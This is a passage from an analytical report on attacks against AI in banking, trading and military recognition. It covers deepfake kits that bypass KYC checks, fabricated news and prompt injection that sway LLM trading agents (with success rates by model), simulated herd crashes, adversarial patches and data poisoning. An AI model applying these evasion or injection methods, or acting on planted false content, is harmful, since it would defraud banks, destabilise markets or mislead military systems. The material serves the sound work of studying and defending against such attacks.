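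Even this may overstate what an applicant could do. The attacks required full knowledge of the model and could move each number by up to a tenth of its range. Incomes vary so widely that an income misstated by that much could be implausible. Card balances usually come from a credit bureau, and *FraudBench* treats bureau records as beyond the borrower's reach. An applicant can lower a balance by paying it down, but may then deserve the better score.

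Training the models on one gradient attack protected them well against another, but much less against random corruption of the data. The protected models' scores also look too high. A protected neural network ranked borrowers correctly about 95% of the time on attacked data, compared with 90% for the ordinary network on unaltered data. False information should not make borrowers easier to judge, so the protected network had probably learned to recognise traces of the attack, which a different method of falsifying data might not leave.

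### Synthetic faces and identity checks

Banks must check who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer" (KYC). Someone opening an account online typically photographs an identity document and then moves their head in front of a camera. Software compares the face in the document with the one on camera and checks for signs of a live person.

American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* (2026) describes a demonstration by Eric Huber, a security specialist at TD Bank. A program called ProKYC creates a false document from stolen personal details and an AI-generated face, then animates the face to make the movements an identity check requires. A virtual camera, software that poses as a webcam, feeds the video into the check. Huber showed a recording of the program passing an exchange's check in five minutes. A version that Huber later described as out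 of date could also imitate a phone's camera, according to NASCUS's *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana* (2026).

The artificial face is an attack on AI because it has to get past the face-recognition model, but the virtual camera exploits ordinary software that does not check where a video comes from. A bank that could confirm the video came from a real camera would block this method even if its face-recognition model were weak.

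Criminals can choose between several products for bypassing identity checks. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Tools Bypass KYC, Fueling Financial Fraud in Crypto and Banking* (2026), an entry in an automated incident monitor, describes a seller whose program alters a face and voice in real time. Developments Today's *An underground market is targeting one of digital finance’s core trust mechanisms* reports that MIT Technology Review found 22 public Telegram channels and groups advertising bypass kits and stolen biometric data.

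Some of these attacks have succeeded, although advertisements may exaggerate. Thomson Reuters' *Breaking down silos fraud risks* cites a government analysis which found that criminals had opened accounts with documents, photographs and videos falsified by AI. The company, which sells fraud-prevention products, also quotes an industry estimate that up to 3% of US bank accounts use invented identities. That figure does not separate identities made with AI from those made without it. None of these sources reports how often banks stop such attempts.

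### Losses from attacks on models

Much AI-assisted fraud deceives a person rather than the bank's models. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee in Hong Kong who wired money after a video call with faked executives, and a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates who approved a $35 million transfer after hearing a cloned voice. A more robust fraud model might still have flagged either payment as unusual.

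Attacks on financial AI itself have a separate literature. Zeng and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, sort them into 17 types by the stage at which they occur:

| Stage | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training and updating | 6 | False labels on past transactions; corrupted updates to a model that several banks train together |
| Use | 4 | Small changes to a few fields of a payment; attacks developed on a substitute model |
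| Operation and monitoring | 7 | Hidden instructions to a language model; faked faces in identity checks |

The list draws on research papers and does not count crimes, so it shows what is technically possible. Its categories can also overlap. For example, the Milan thief's transfers belong to the second stage when they get through and to the first when the bank retrains on them.

Official figures have no equivalent categories. In 2025, the FBI's complaint centre recorded losses of $20.9 billion, of which $893 million, or about 4%, came from complaints it labelled as AI-related. PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025* notes that this was the first annual report to count such complaints separately. The label covers schemes that refer to AI, and does not show whether the AI was the criminal's tool or the target. The FBI's list of 26 crime types includes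 investment fraud, identity theft and ransomware, but not attacks on a company's AI.

The FBI therefore attributes no specific losses to attacks on banks' models, and the sums in the Milan study are simulated. The true losses are unknown, but they are unlikely to be zero if criminals are opening accounts with artificial faces. When a stolen payment gets through, it is hard to tell whether the thief designed the transfer to evade the model or was lucky. A bank's own records could help. A series of refused transfers across several accounts, each smaller than the last, followed by one that succeeds, would suggest that somebody was testing the system.

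## False news and trading systems

Misleading a trading system can be easier than testing a bank's fraud filter. A thief has to send payments through the filter to test it, but many trading systems read public news, and anyone can publish something false.

### The false tweet of April 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Wang, Kisling and Lam (2013) described the market's reaction for Bloomberg in *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans*. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fell from about 1,578 when the tweet appeared at 1:07 pm to 1,563 by 1:10. The drop was just under 1%, but it took $136 billion off the companies' combined value.

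At 1:12 the AP announced that the report was false. A minute later, stocks, bonds and oil were trading near their earlier prices, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Stocks briefly drop on fake bomb tweet* (2013). The S&P 500 closed 1% up on the day.

The $136 billion was a paper loss, calculated by applying the fall in each share price to all of a company's shares, although only a few of them were traded in those minutes. Investors who sold near the bottom had real losses, and whoever bought from them made a profit.

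Traders' accounts suggest that the text led to the crash in four steps:

1. A program searched trusted news sources for combinations of alarming words, found them in the tweet and sold.
2. Other programs, which followed prices and did not read news, reacted to the fall by selling too.
3. Programs that had been offering to buy cancelled their offers, so each further sale moved prices more.
4. The lower prices may have triggered stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a price falls to a set level.

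Rogow (2013) reported the first step in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, and also reported that two weeks later regulators had still not identified the firm responsible. The programmers and traders Rogow spoke to thought a fairly small firm could have started the fall.

Prices recovered once buyers learned that the report was false. Some people had checked it themselves without waiting for the AP. Jonathan Corpina, a trader at the New York Stock Exchange, phoned a client who worked two blocks from the White House and could see that nothing was happening.

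### Fabricated news and a trading agent

A language model can tell what a report means, which a keyword program cannot, so it might be harder to fool. Wang and Saxena tested this in their October 2026 study of information injection. Their agent makes one call to the small model GPT-4o-mini. It receives a stock's prices and technical indicators, its own current position and the day's news, and answers buy, sell or hold with a number of shares. Across 15 American stocks and about 10,000 decisions, the team recorded the agent's decision on ordinary news, added a fabricated item and checked whether the decision changed. When they repeated the test 150 times without adding anything, the decision never changed, so chance does not explain the results.

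Prompt injection succeeded in 14% of attempts, compared with 62% for fabricated news. The 14% figure is slightly too low because a quarter of the injections tried to misuse tools that this agent did not have. Without those attempts, the rate is 16%.

False reports of a specific event worked best, succeeding in 79% of attempts, compared with 51% for vague statements that opinion had turned for or against a company. Two short reports of misconduct by executives changed the decision every time on all 15 stocks. Adding as many as 240 other headlines did not weaken the effect, but those headlines were about the wider economy and none contradicted the false claim.

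The agent usually ignored a report about a different company, and a cautious trading policy cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 28% in a test on five stocks. One report that had always worked stopped working entirely when the team removed either its named source or its sense of urgency. Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility rather than to evidence, but the wording test used one stock and five repetitions for each version.

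An attacker could often choose the direction of the trade. In a separate set of tests based on typical market events, 87% of the changed decisions went the way the false report implied. But the attacker had no control over whether the trade lost money. In a simulation with $10,000 of savings and $10,000 of borrowed money, two months of false good news left the victims $1,309 better off on average, because the stocks happened to rise. A campaign of false bad news cost them $309. The attacker would also need money to trade with in order to profit.

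### Why a filter cannot rely on the text

A filter that judges news items by their wording alone will block true reports along with similarly worded false ones. Suppose an agent receives 100 reports of executives' arrests in a year, 10 of them false, and the false ones are as well written as the true ones. A filter strict enough to block eight of the false reports would also block about 72 of the 90 true ones, so the agent would miss most of the news it was supposed to act on.

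This argument does not apply to fakes that leave traces in the text. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026), Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov altered real headlines in ways a reader would not notice, by swapping in look-alike letters from other alphabets and adding hidden text. They gave the altered headlines to nine models that rate news as good or bad for a stock, inside a trading system that combined the ratings with a price forecast. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that altering the headlines on a single day cut the annual return by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.7 points in the worst case. FinBERT, a model built for financial text, misjudged 67% of headlines under one method and 99% under the other.

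A program that converts unusual letters to ordinary ones and deletes hidden text should stop much of this, but it would not stop a false report written in plain English.

A system needs information from outside the text to recognise a well-written fake. Provenance checks can help, but the 2013 tweet came from the AP's real account and would have passed one. A second, independent source is stronger evidence, and Corpina's phone call was a check of this kind. However, a trader who waits for confirmation may lose the advantage of acting early.

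### Results by model and by design

In most of these experiments, the model saw the added item labelled as adversarial. The team also ran a more realistic test on three stocks, placing 12 of the most effective false items, unlabelled, among ordinary headlines. The table shows how often each model changed its decision.

| Model | Labelled | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
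| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

A test that used only labelled items would have made Claude look immune. The unlabelled items also appeared first in the feed and the labelled ones last, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

Larger models resisted some attacks. GPT-4o ignored fake technical indicators because they conflicted with the real ones it had received, but concrete false claims still changed 93% of its decisions. They changed 43% of decisions by GPT-5, which reasons before answering. Wang and Saxena consider concrete claims the most dangerous kind, so this difference makes their conclusion that reasoning is no defence seem too strong. They based it on all the attacks in this test, across which GPT-5 did about as badly as GPT-4o. The 93% and 43% rates come from only two false reports and five stocks.

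Many trading systems divide the work among several agents. The team compared three such designs with a single agent on eight stocks:

| Design | How it reaches a decision | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One model reads everything and trades | 75% |
| Linear | A news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader | 28% |
| Star | Three analysts work separately, and another agent combines their views for a trader | 9% |
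| Debate | Three analysts discuss the case for two rounds, and a trader reads the discussion | 74% |

In the star design, the agent that combines the views can compare a false claim with analyses based on the company's finances and share price. It then passes a hedged summary to the trader. In the debate, the analysts tend to persuade one another to accept the claim, and the trader receives three analyses that agree.

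The star design would probably ignore much true breaking news as well. The team checked that it traded normally on ordinary days, but did not test it on dramatic news that was true. A small investor might accept missing such news, but a firm that makes its money by reacting first would not.

### A crash in a simulated market

An agent that acts on false news mainly affects its owner, but hundreds of agents selling the same stock can also harm other investors. Wang and Saxena (2026) studied this danger in September in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*. They first reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and none described checking both where a news item came from and whether another source confirmed it. Seven designs had released code, none of which enforced a limit on losses or positions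 outside the model. But these were research prototypes that could not send orders to a broker, so a company that built a product from one might add such limits.

The team then gave three newer models 300 shares each and an unsourced false report of an official investigation. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole holding.

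The team also replayed the 2013 tweet. Luna almost always held its shares, usually explaining that the report needed confirmation. Gemini sold in 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the hack or called the item a hoax. When the team replaced Obama's name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. It had apparently memorised the famous hoax, which would not help it with a new one.

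These decisions went into a simulated market for one stock with a true value of $100. The agents take turns to decide, so that each one acts once every four minutes. "Value traders" know the true value and buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price falls below it. Under steady selling, the price therefore settles where their buying matches the sales:

fall in dollars = shares sold per second ÷ 80

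If an ordinary seller sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the formula gives a price fall of $2.50. In the simulation, the price fell by 2.6%. If 400 agents hold the same 120,000 shares, about 93% of them see the false report and sell roughly 112,000 shares within four minutes, or 467 a second. The formula then gives a fall of $5.83. The price fell further in the simulation, by about 9.6% on average, because the orders arrive in blocks of 300 shares and the price becomes more sensitive when trading is volatile.

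The team defined a crash as a fall of at least 5%. With agents that behaved like DeepSeek, the false report caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200 and 100% with 400. The price recovered within minutes, as in 2013, but the owners of the 400 agents ended up 5.2% worse off on average than if they had kept their shares. Anyone who had bet on a fall before publishing the report would have profited.

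### Controls outside the model

The team tested several controls with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Control | Average deepest fall |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| The trading pause that US exchanges use | 8.2% |
| Limits on each agent's position and losses | 3.6% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% |
| Automatic halt and limits | 1.1% |
| Confirmation from a second source | 0.1% |

The automatic halt freezes the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall in price. The rule uses only prices, so it does not require checking whether the news is true. Its drawback is that it also stopped Gemini agents 2.4 times, and DeepSeek agents 0.6 times, in an average hour without any shock.

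Confirmation worked best because the simulated attacker could not fake a second source. When confirmation failed for half of the agents, 88% of runs crashed. Adding the automatic halt and the limits prevented all of those crashes.

The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. A stop-loss order, which sells at that point instead, led to much worse price falls. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks because each wave of sales triggered the next.

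The false report never triggered the exchange pause, which depends on how far the price is from its average over the previous five minutes. The selling was spread over four minutes, so that average fell along with the price. The pauses in force in 2013 did not start either, because no large stock fell far enough.

### Identical agents, a shared feed and whole-position orders

The crash depends on many agents doing the same thing at about the same time. The team relaxed the assumptions one by one. The table gives the share of runs with a crash.

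| Change to the simulation | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 93% | 100% |
| Agents use three different models | 92% | 100% |
| Owners have five different investment styles | 4% | 100% |
| The report reaches only half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent splits its sale into two orders | 13% to 17% | 100% |
| Each agent splits its sale into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent has its own decision interval, from 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

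Using three different models barely helped, because all three tended to sell on the same headline. The other changes increased the number of agents needed to cause a crash. Varying the decision interval had the greatest effect, and a shared interval is also the least realistic assumption, since real owners choose their own schedules. Even so, 600 agents with different intervals caused a crash in 97% of runs.

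Real agents would differ in all of these ways at once, and the team did not test the changes together, so the number needed for a crash could be much higher than 400. It could also be lower, because the simulated value traders always ignore the false report and keep buying. In 2013, according to Corpina, programs withdrew their offers to buy when prices fell.

The size of the market also matters. The 400 agents hold $12 million of a stock that the team compares to a thinly traded one. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run.

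### How many agents are trading

American brokers began to offer trading by AI agents only in 2026. Public, an online broker, launched it on 31 March and Robinhood followed on 27 May, according to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe*. Wang and Saxena write that by September Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which agents could trade, and note that 1,500 agents would be about 1% of that number.

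That comparison shows only that there are enough accounts. For the simulated crash to happen, the 1,500 agents would each need to hold about $30,000 of the same stock, see the same false report and sell without asking their owners. A small company that is popular with private investors is a more plausible target than Apple or Microsoft.

Professional firms have more money but appear to be more cautious. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this "could change quickly". Breeden warned that agents responding similarly to the same triggers could make prices swing more in a crisis. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations of what makes agents act as a herd. Breeden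 also raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market.

The speech was most immediately concerned with cyberattacks, and it did not predict a crash or discuss false news as a trigger. Seers (2026), in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, still saw a possible change of policy, because the Bank had long said that existing rules were sufficient.

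On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent 13 questions to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. They asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk that agents would act on manipulated information, prompt injections or social media rumours, and whether similar agents could cause herding. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on positions and order sizes, which resemble some of the controls in the simulation. The legislators pointed out that brokers say in their own disclosures that they do not supervise, monitor or audit the agents that customers connect, and therefore asked who would be legally responsible when an agent made a bad trade.

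### How a visible crash could affect confidence

Everyone can see a stock market crash, whereas a hospital may never discover that someone has poisoned its diagnostic model. A crash can also hurt people who have never used AI, such as a saver whose stop-loss order sells at the lowest price of the day.

Investors buy shares partly because they expect to sell them later at a fair price. If they believed an anonymous post could move a price by 10%, some might avoid smaller companies or leave the market. Professional traders might withdraw their offers sooner when the next strange headline appeared, which would deepen any fall in price. They might also hesitate over true reports, so prices would take longer to reflect real events.

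An agent that sells on false news has done what its owner asked, so the developer has no fault to fix, but confidence in AI could still suffer. An owner who lost money and then learned that the broker had never monitored the agent might reasonably stop using it. Other people might become wary of AI in banking generally, including fraud checks that had nothing to do with the crash.

After the 2013 hoax, Walter Todd, who managed investments in South Carolina, told Wang and colleagues that it was "unnerving" for such a large market to move like that. Barry Schwartz, a fund manager in Toronto, advised people not to let computers rule their investments. But share prices ended the day higher, so the hoax did not drive investors away even briefly.

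Markets may not recover that quickly from other false reports. Reporters could check within minutes whether there had been an explosion at the White House. A false report of fraud at a small company might take days to disprove, and its shareholders would have to decide what to do in the meantime.

In May 2010, a "flash crash" briefly erased $862 billion from the US stock market. Regulators and exchanges later redesigned their trading pauses, partly to increase confidence in the market. The redesigned pause is the one that failed to start in the simulation.

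## Deceiving military recognition systems

Armed forces hid equipment and built dummy tanks long before AI. Software now searches much of the video, radar imagery and radio traffic that analysts have no time to go through, so an enemy may need to fool only the software. The enemy usually has to do this from a distance, by changing what a camera or radar picks up, whereas a dishonest borrower can type a false figure straight into a lender's system.

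### RAND's image test

In a 2022 RAND study, Zhang and colleagues examined how hard it is to deceive military recognition systems. They imagined US forces looking for one valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted speech. In this scenario, AI sorts the data and people check only what it reports, so nobody reviews what it misses. The team tested each type of sensor separately, using public data and models that were common at the time, so the figures describe an older generation of AI.

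The team ran the first test entirely on a computer. They trained a simple model on CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories, including cars, dogs and ships, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. The attackers built a substitute model from whatever they knew about the target.

| What the attacker has | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Neither the training data nor the model's design | 18% |
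| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| Full knowledge, including the learned values | 8% |

Random guessing among ten equally common categories would score 10%. Keeping everything secret therefore raised the defender's score by ten percentage points, but the model was useless with or without secrecy.

This result fits poorly with part of the study's main conclusion, that attacks are difficult because they require so much knowledge. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker without the training data still has to collect and label similar pictures. They also suspect that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that a good substitute is unusually easy to build. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%.

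The team considered training several models on separate parts of the data, so that the defender could switch to a spare if an enemy stole the one in use. This defence backfired because the models, each trained on a third of the data, were weaker. They scored only 10% to 12% under an attack in which the full model scored 18%.

The attack also changed every pixel of the picture, which an enemy cannot normally do to a distant camera.

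### A Jeep, a drone and printed patches

For a more realistic test, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around remote high desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They attached printed adversarial patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. The patches targeted three detection models, and the team had full knowledge of each.

When the team added the patches digitally to existing images, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches were much less effective. They could still cause errors at 100 feet, and in one example a model detected the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the patches stopped working.

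Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with sample images but do not give a detection rate for the filmed test. The models were also poorly suited to the scene. None had a category for Jeeps, and one trained on satellite images of built-up areas often labelled the Jeep a building.

Distance is the attacker's main problem. With the same lens, a patch must be 250 times as wide at 25,000 feet as at 100 feet to fill the same part of the picture. A military camera may have a much longer lens, which would reduce that factor, but the team still estimates that a patch would need to be at least as big as a football field. An enemy might be able to lay out a patch that size at an airfield, but it would not fit on a truck.

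The height limit is less reassuring for small attack drones, which pass through the last 100 feet to reach a target. The team did not test that case. A patch that worked only at such close range might take effect too late to save the vehicle.

### One sighting every 3.3 seconds

Suppose that a patch works far better than the printed ones did and hides a moving vehicle in 99% of video frames. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the AI would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. At 30 frames a second, with a 1% chance of a sighting in each frame, the average wait is:

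1 ÷ (30 × 0.01) = 3.3 seconds

If an attack hides a vehicle from a recognition system in 99% of frames, and the camera records 30 frames a second, the system will still detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds on average. A vehicle travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 150 feet in that time, so tracking software could join the sightings into a route. If detection in each frame is independent, the chance of the vehicle going unseen for ten seconds, or 300 frames, is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

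The calculation assumes that failures are independent, meaning that a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. The study states this assumption in a note but does not test it. In real video, frames a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same scene from the same angle, so a patch that hides the vehicle in one frame will probably hide it in the next.

The table shows the results when the view changes enough to affect detection only once a second, or once every ten seconds. The AI still detects the vehicle in 1% of frames on average, but the detections come in clusters.

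| How often the result can change | Average wait for a sighting | Chance of no sighting in 10 seconds | Chance of no sighting in a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 3.3 seconds | 5% | Almost zero |
| Every second | About 100 seconds | 90% | 55% |
| Every 10 seconds | About 17 minutes | 99% | 94% |

In 100 seconds, the same vehicle would travel more than three-quarters of a mile. It could reach a tunnel or a town before the AI found it.

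RAND's conclusion partly withstands this objection. The drone and the vehicle both move, and the Jeep test showed that a patch's effect depends heavily on how large it looks, so whether the patch works may change often. Assuming a 99% success rate also favours the attacker. Clustered failures can even help the defender, because a system may require two detections in a row before it raises an alarm. If the patch's failures were independent, two in a row would take more than five minutes on average. If each sighting lasted a full second, the first sighting would be enough to raise the alarm.

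Only field measurements could show how quickly the result changes in practice. The argument also applies only to video. If a satellite takes a single photograph, the AI has one chance to detect the vehicle, and a patch that works 99% of the time would hide it 99% of the time.

### Radar and intercepted speech

Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed picture from echoes it collects as the aircraft or satellite carrying it moves. It works at night and can penetrate vegetation. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in radar images, then simulated small reflectors that produce bright spots.

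The team scored the model from 0 to 100 on how well it both located and identified the vehicles. The model scored 57 without reflectors and 32 with a reflector on each vehicle. Scattering the reflectors at random had no effect. After they retrained the model on images that included the reflectors, it scored 56.

The recovery shows that a defender who knows about a trick can train a model to cope with it. But the team tested the retrained model against the same trick, and an enemy could change tactics. Large enough reflectors might hide the whole scene, although such a bright area would probably make an analyst look more closely. Some transmitters can put false objects into a radar picture, but they would deceive people as well as AI. The team therefore concluded that, leaving hacking aside, AI adds little to radar's existing weaknesses.

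For intercepted speech, the team used a model that identifies speakers. It was correct for 82% of unaltered Mandarin recordings. A mathematically designed attack reduced accuracy to 70%, but simply adding static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording quality reduced it to 32%. Playing the voice more quietly reduced it to 75%.

This comparison puts the designed attack at a disadvantage, because the attack was meant to fool software that turns speech into text. On a digital file, it made such software transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", although listeners would notice no difference. When the team sent recordings over a real radio, the software could not transcribe the altered or the unaltered ones because there was too much ordinary radio static.

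Attacks on speech software were already improving quickly. Zhang and colleagues describe a method from 2021 that needed no access to the model's internals. It succeeded in 70% to 100% of tests when the audio was played through a loudspeaker, though typically in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. The researchers thought speech AI might soon create additional risks for armed forces.

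The team also tried to reproduce other researchers' attacks. Many worked, but some did not, and the team suspected that those papers had shown only their best examples.

### How to combine the sensors

The study recommends combining sensors, but the benefit depends on how the system combines their detections. Suppose each of three sensors independently detects an asset 90% of the time. A system that requires at least two to agree will find the asset 97% of the time. If an enemy blinds one sensor, the other two must both detect the asset, which happens only 81% of the time. A system that needs only one detection would still find the asset 99% of the time with the two remaining sensors, but it would raise many more false alarms.

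Sensors can also fail together. Zhang and colleagues discuss the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and a laser scanner, but its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each change erased the record of the pedestrian's movement, so the car could not predict that their paths would cross. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote among them would also have failed.

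That case involved no attacker, and the team did not test a combined military system under attack. The team's argument for combining sensors is therefore based on reasoning and the lessons of one accident.

### What RAND left out

The study did not test decoys, which are meant to make the AI report something that isn't there. Too many false reports can overwhelm the people who check them. If analysts can review 60 reports an hour, and the AI sends them 20 real targets and 200 decoys in that time, checking at random will cover only five or six of the real ones on average. Commanders might eventually ignore the AI altogether. The defender can also use decoys to train the AI, so a crude one may not work for long. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough, and that decoys must also imitate an aircraft's signature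 and normal pattern of activity.

The study also did not test attacks from inside a military network, although the success of its digital patches suggests such attacks could work far better than printed patches. An enemy inside the network would avoid most of the problems with distance, lighting and viewing angle that make the study's conclusion reassuring.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

The best-known battlefield case began in 2023, when satellite images showed Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base with tyres covering their wings. DroneXL (2024) reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of bombers at the Arctic base of Olenya in October 2024.

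Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, mentioned the tyres on Russian aircraft at a public discussion in September 2024. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats the remark as official confirmation of Russia's motive. Moore made the narrower claim that many computer-vision models struggle to recognise a plane with tyres on its wings, and did not mention any Ukrainian weapon that had missed because of them. Others have suggested that the tyres were meant to physically protect the aircraft from drones.

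It is also unclear whether the tyres were meant to deceive a trained AI model. Ukraine had received missiles that compare an infrared picture of the target with stored images, and some software of this kind may not learn from examples.

Russia has also painted the outlines of bombers on the ground at Engels-2. An earlier report in The War Zone describes dark paint on Russian warships, probably meant to disguise their outlines from the same type of missile. There is good evidence that these attempts took place, but not that they succeeded.

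| Case | Did it happen? | Was image-recognition software the target? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres on bombers | Yes, satellite images show them | Probably, according to a US military technologist's remark and journalists' analysis | No public evidence |
| Painted outlines of bombers | Yes, satellite images show them | Probably, but journalists inferred it | No public evidence |
| Dark paint on warships | Yes, journalists reported the new paint schemes | Probably, but journalists inferred it | No public evidence |

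Ukrainian drones destroyed an estimated 11 Russian strategic bombers on 1 June 2025, according to *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025). The raid shows that the bombers were still vulnerable. It would be evidence about whether the tyres deceive recognition systems only if the bombers had been covered in tyres and the drones had used automatic recognition to find their targets.

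If the tyres did work, they would support Gilmer and colleagues' argument that attackers prefer easy methods, because using tyres requires no knowledge of any model. They would not contradict RAND's finding about patches, since a parked bomber does not move and tyres can cover much of its wings.

Moore worried mainly about how slowly armed forces adapt. If it took six months to retrain a model to recognise planes with tyres, the enemy could put something else on the wings the next day. Zhang and colleagues were more optimistic, estimating that a military could develop a countermeasure in days or weeks and install the software in hours. But the work can start only after somebody notices the attack, and they say noticing it depends partly on luck.

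### What SABER will test

DARPA set up its SABER programme because the risks to battlefield AI in real operations "remain largely unknown". That uncertainty applies to the sceptical case as well as the alarming one, because the evidence from a Jeep in the desert does not come from a military operation either.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes field exercises that last at least seven days. The red team can combine physical objects, hacking and electronic interference, as long as the result affects the AI. The self-driving vehicles and aircraft under test have several kinds of sensor, and the red team has to consider all of them.

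The red team's knowledge of the system varies between tests, from full to almost none. This should show whether secrecy protects a real vehicle better than it protected RAND's simple image model. The exercises also cover poisoned training data and digital access, both of which RAND left out, but they exclude language models. DARPA wants to find weaknesses rather than develop defences, although the red team will share what it learns with the vehicles' operators.

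The programme may not show how often a real enemy would succeed, which is the question that matters most to a commander. In its presentation to possible contractors, DARPA (2025) hypothesised that a red team with the latest combined techniques will assess battlefield AI better than one without them. A positive result would show that the techniques are useful, but an enemy's success rate also depends on its skill, access and other options.

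DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract in 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million DARPA contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The contract database GovContractFinder lists a DARPA award of about $4.7 million on 1 February 2026, under *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, but doesn't name the recipient.

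None of these announcements includes results, and Kitware's work should continue until 2028. The public may learn little even then, because participants in the exercises need a security clearance and contractors must get DARPA's approval before publishing anything.

### Poisoned military data

An enemy could also corrupt a recognition system before deployment. Hershkovitz warns that poisoned training data could make a model miss enemy forces or mistake friendly ones for targets. Defence agencies often adapt public models for their own use, so an attacker might influence a classified system without entering a classified network. Satellite systems are a particular concern because the AI's reports may be hard to check on the ground. Poisoned supply and maintenance forecasts could slowly reduce an army's readiness while looking like ordinary errors.

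A backdoor is in one respect more useful to an army than to someone attacking a hospital, because an army can paint the trigger on its own vehicles. The trigger would still have to be visible to the enemy's sensors, so the distance problem that made RAND's patches ineffective could affect it too.

Hershkovitz calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but the memorandum's four main real-world examples are all non-military: a Microsoft chatbot, manipulated public datasets, a Russian-linked propaganda network and the warfarin experiment. The memorandum's sources for the claim about missed and mistaken targets include the RAND study, which did not test poisoning, and an essay by Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, which reports no experiment.

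In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Conti argues that the United States should secretly poison the military AI of rivals such as China and Russia. Recruiting an engineer who works on the enemy's system would be the surest method, but also the hardest and riskiest. Such an operation would need the president's authorisation and notice to Congress. Conti says only that corrupted data "may statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification".

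Conti sees part of the benefit as psychological, because an enemy that suspected poisoning might stop trusting its targeting software and return to slower human methods. Hershkovitz similarly warns that suspicion alone could lead commanders to overrule or abandon AI. A rumour of poisoning could therefore help an attacker even if the model was sound.

The plan could endanger civilians, because an enemy might keep using the damaged system, and a weapon that is worse at recognising American vehicles may also be worse at recognising civilians. Conti acknowledges this risk and suggests limiting the corruption to clearly military situations. Conti also concedes that the United States is particularly exposed to the same tactic, since its armed forces and their suppliers use open, commercial and foreign data. The essay is a personal argument and does not describe US policy or any actual operation.

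Shaza Arif suggests in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, that deceiving military recognition systems could lead to escalation. For example, poisoned sonar software might confuse friendly ships with hostile ones, and a commander who acted on the false data could start a conflict that neither side intended.

### Language models in planning

Armed forces have begun to use language models and agents for other kinds of work. Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO staff built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help during an exercise in November 2026. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, describes American war games in which the human players get a review tool with a language model. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Maven, the US military's targeting and intelligence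 platform, had been running Anthropic's model Claude when the war with Iran began. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision.

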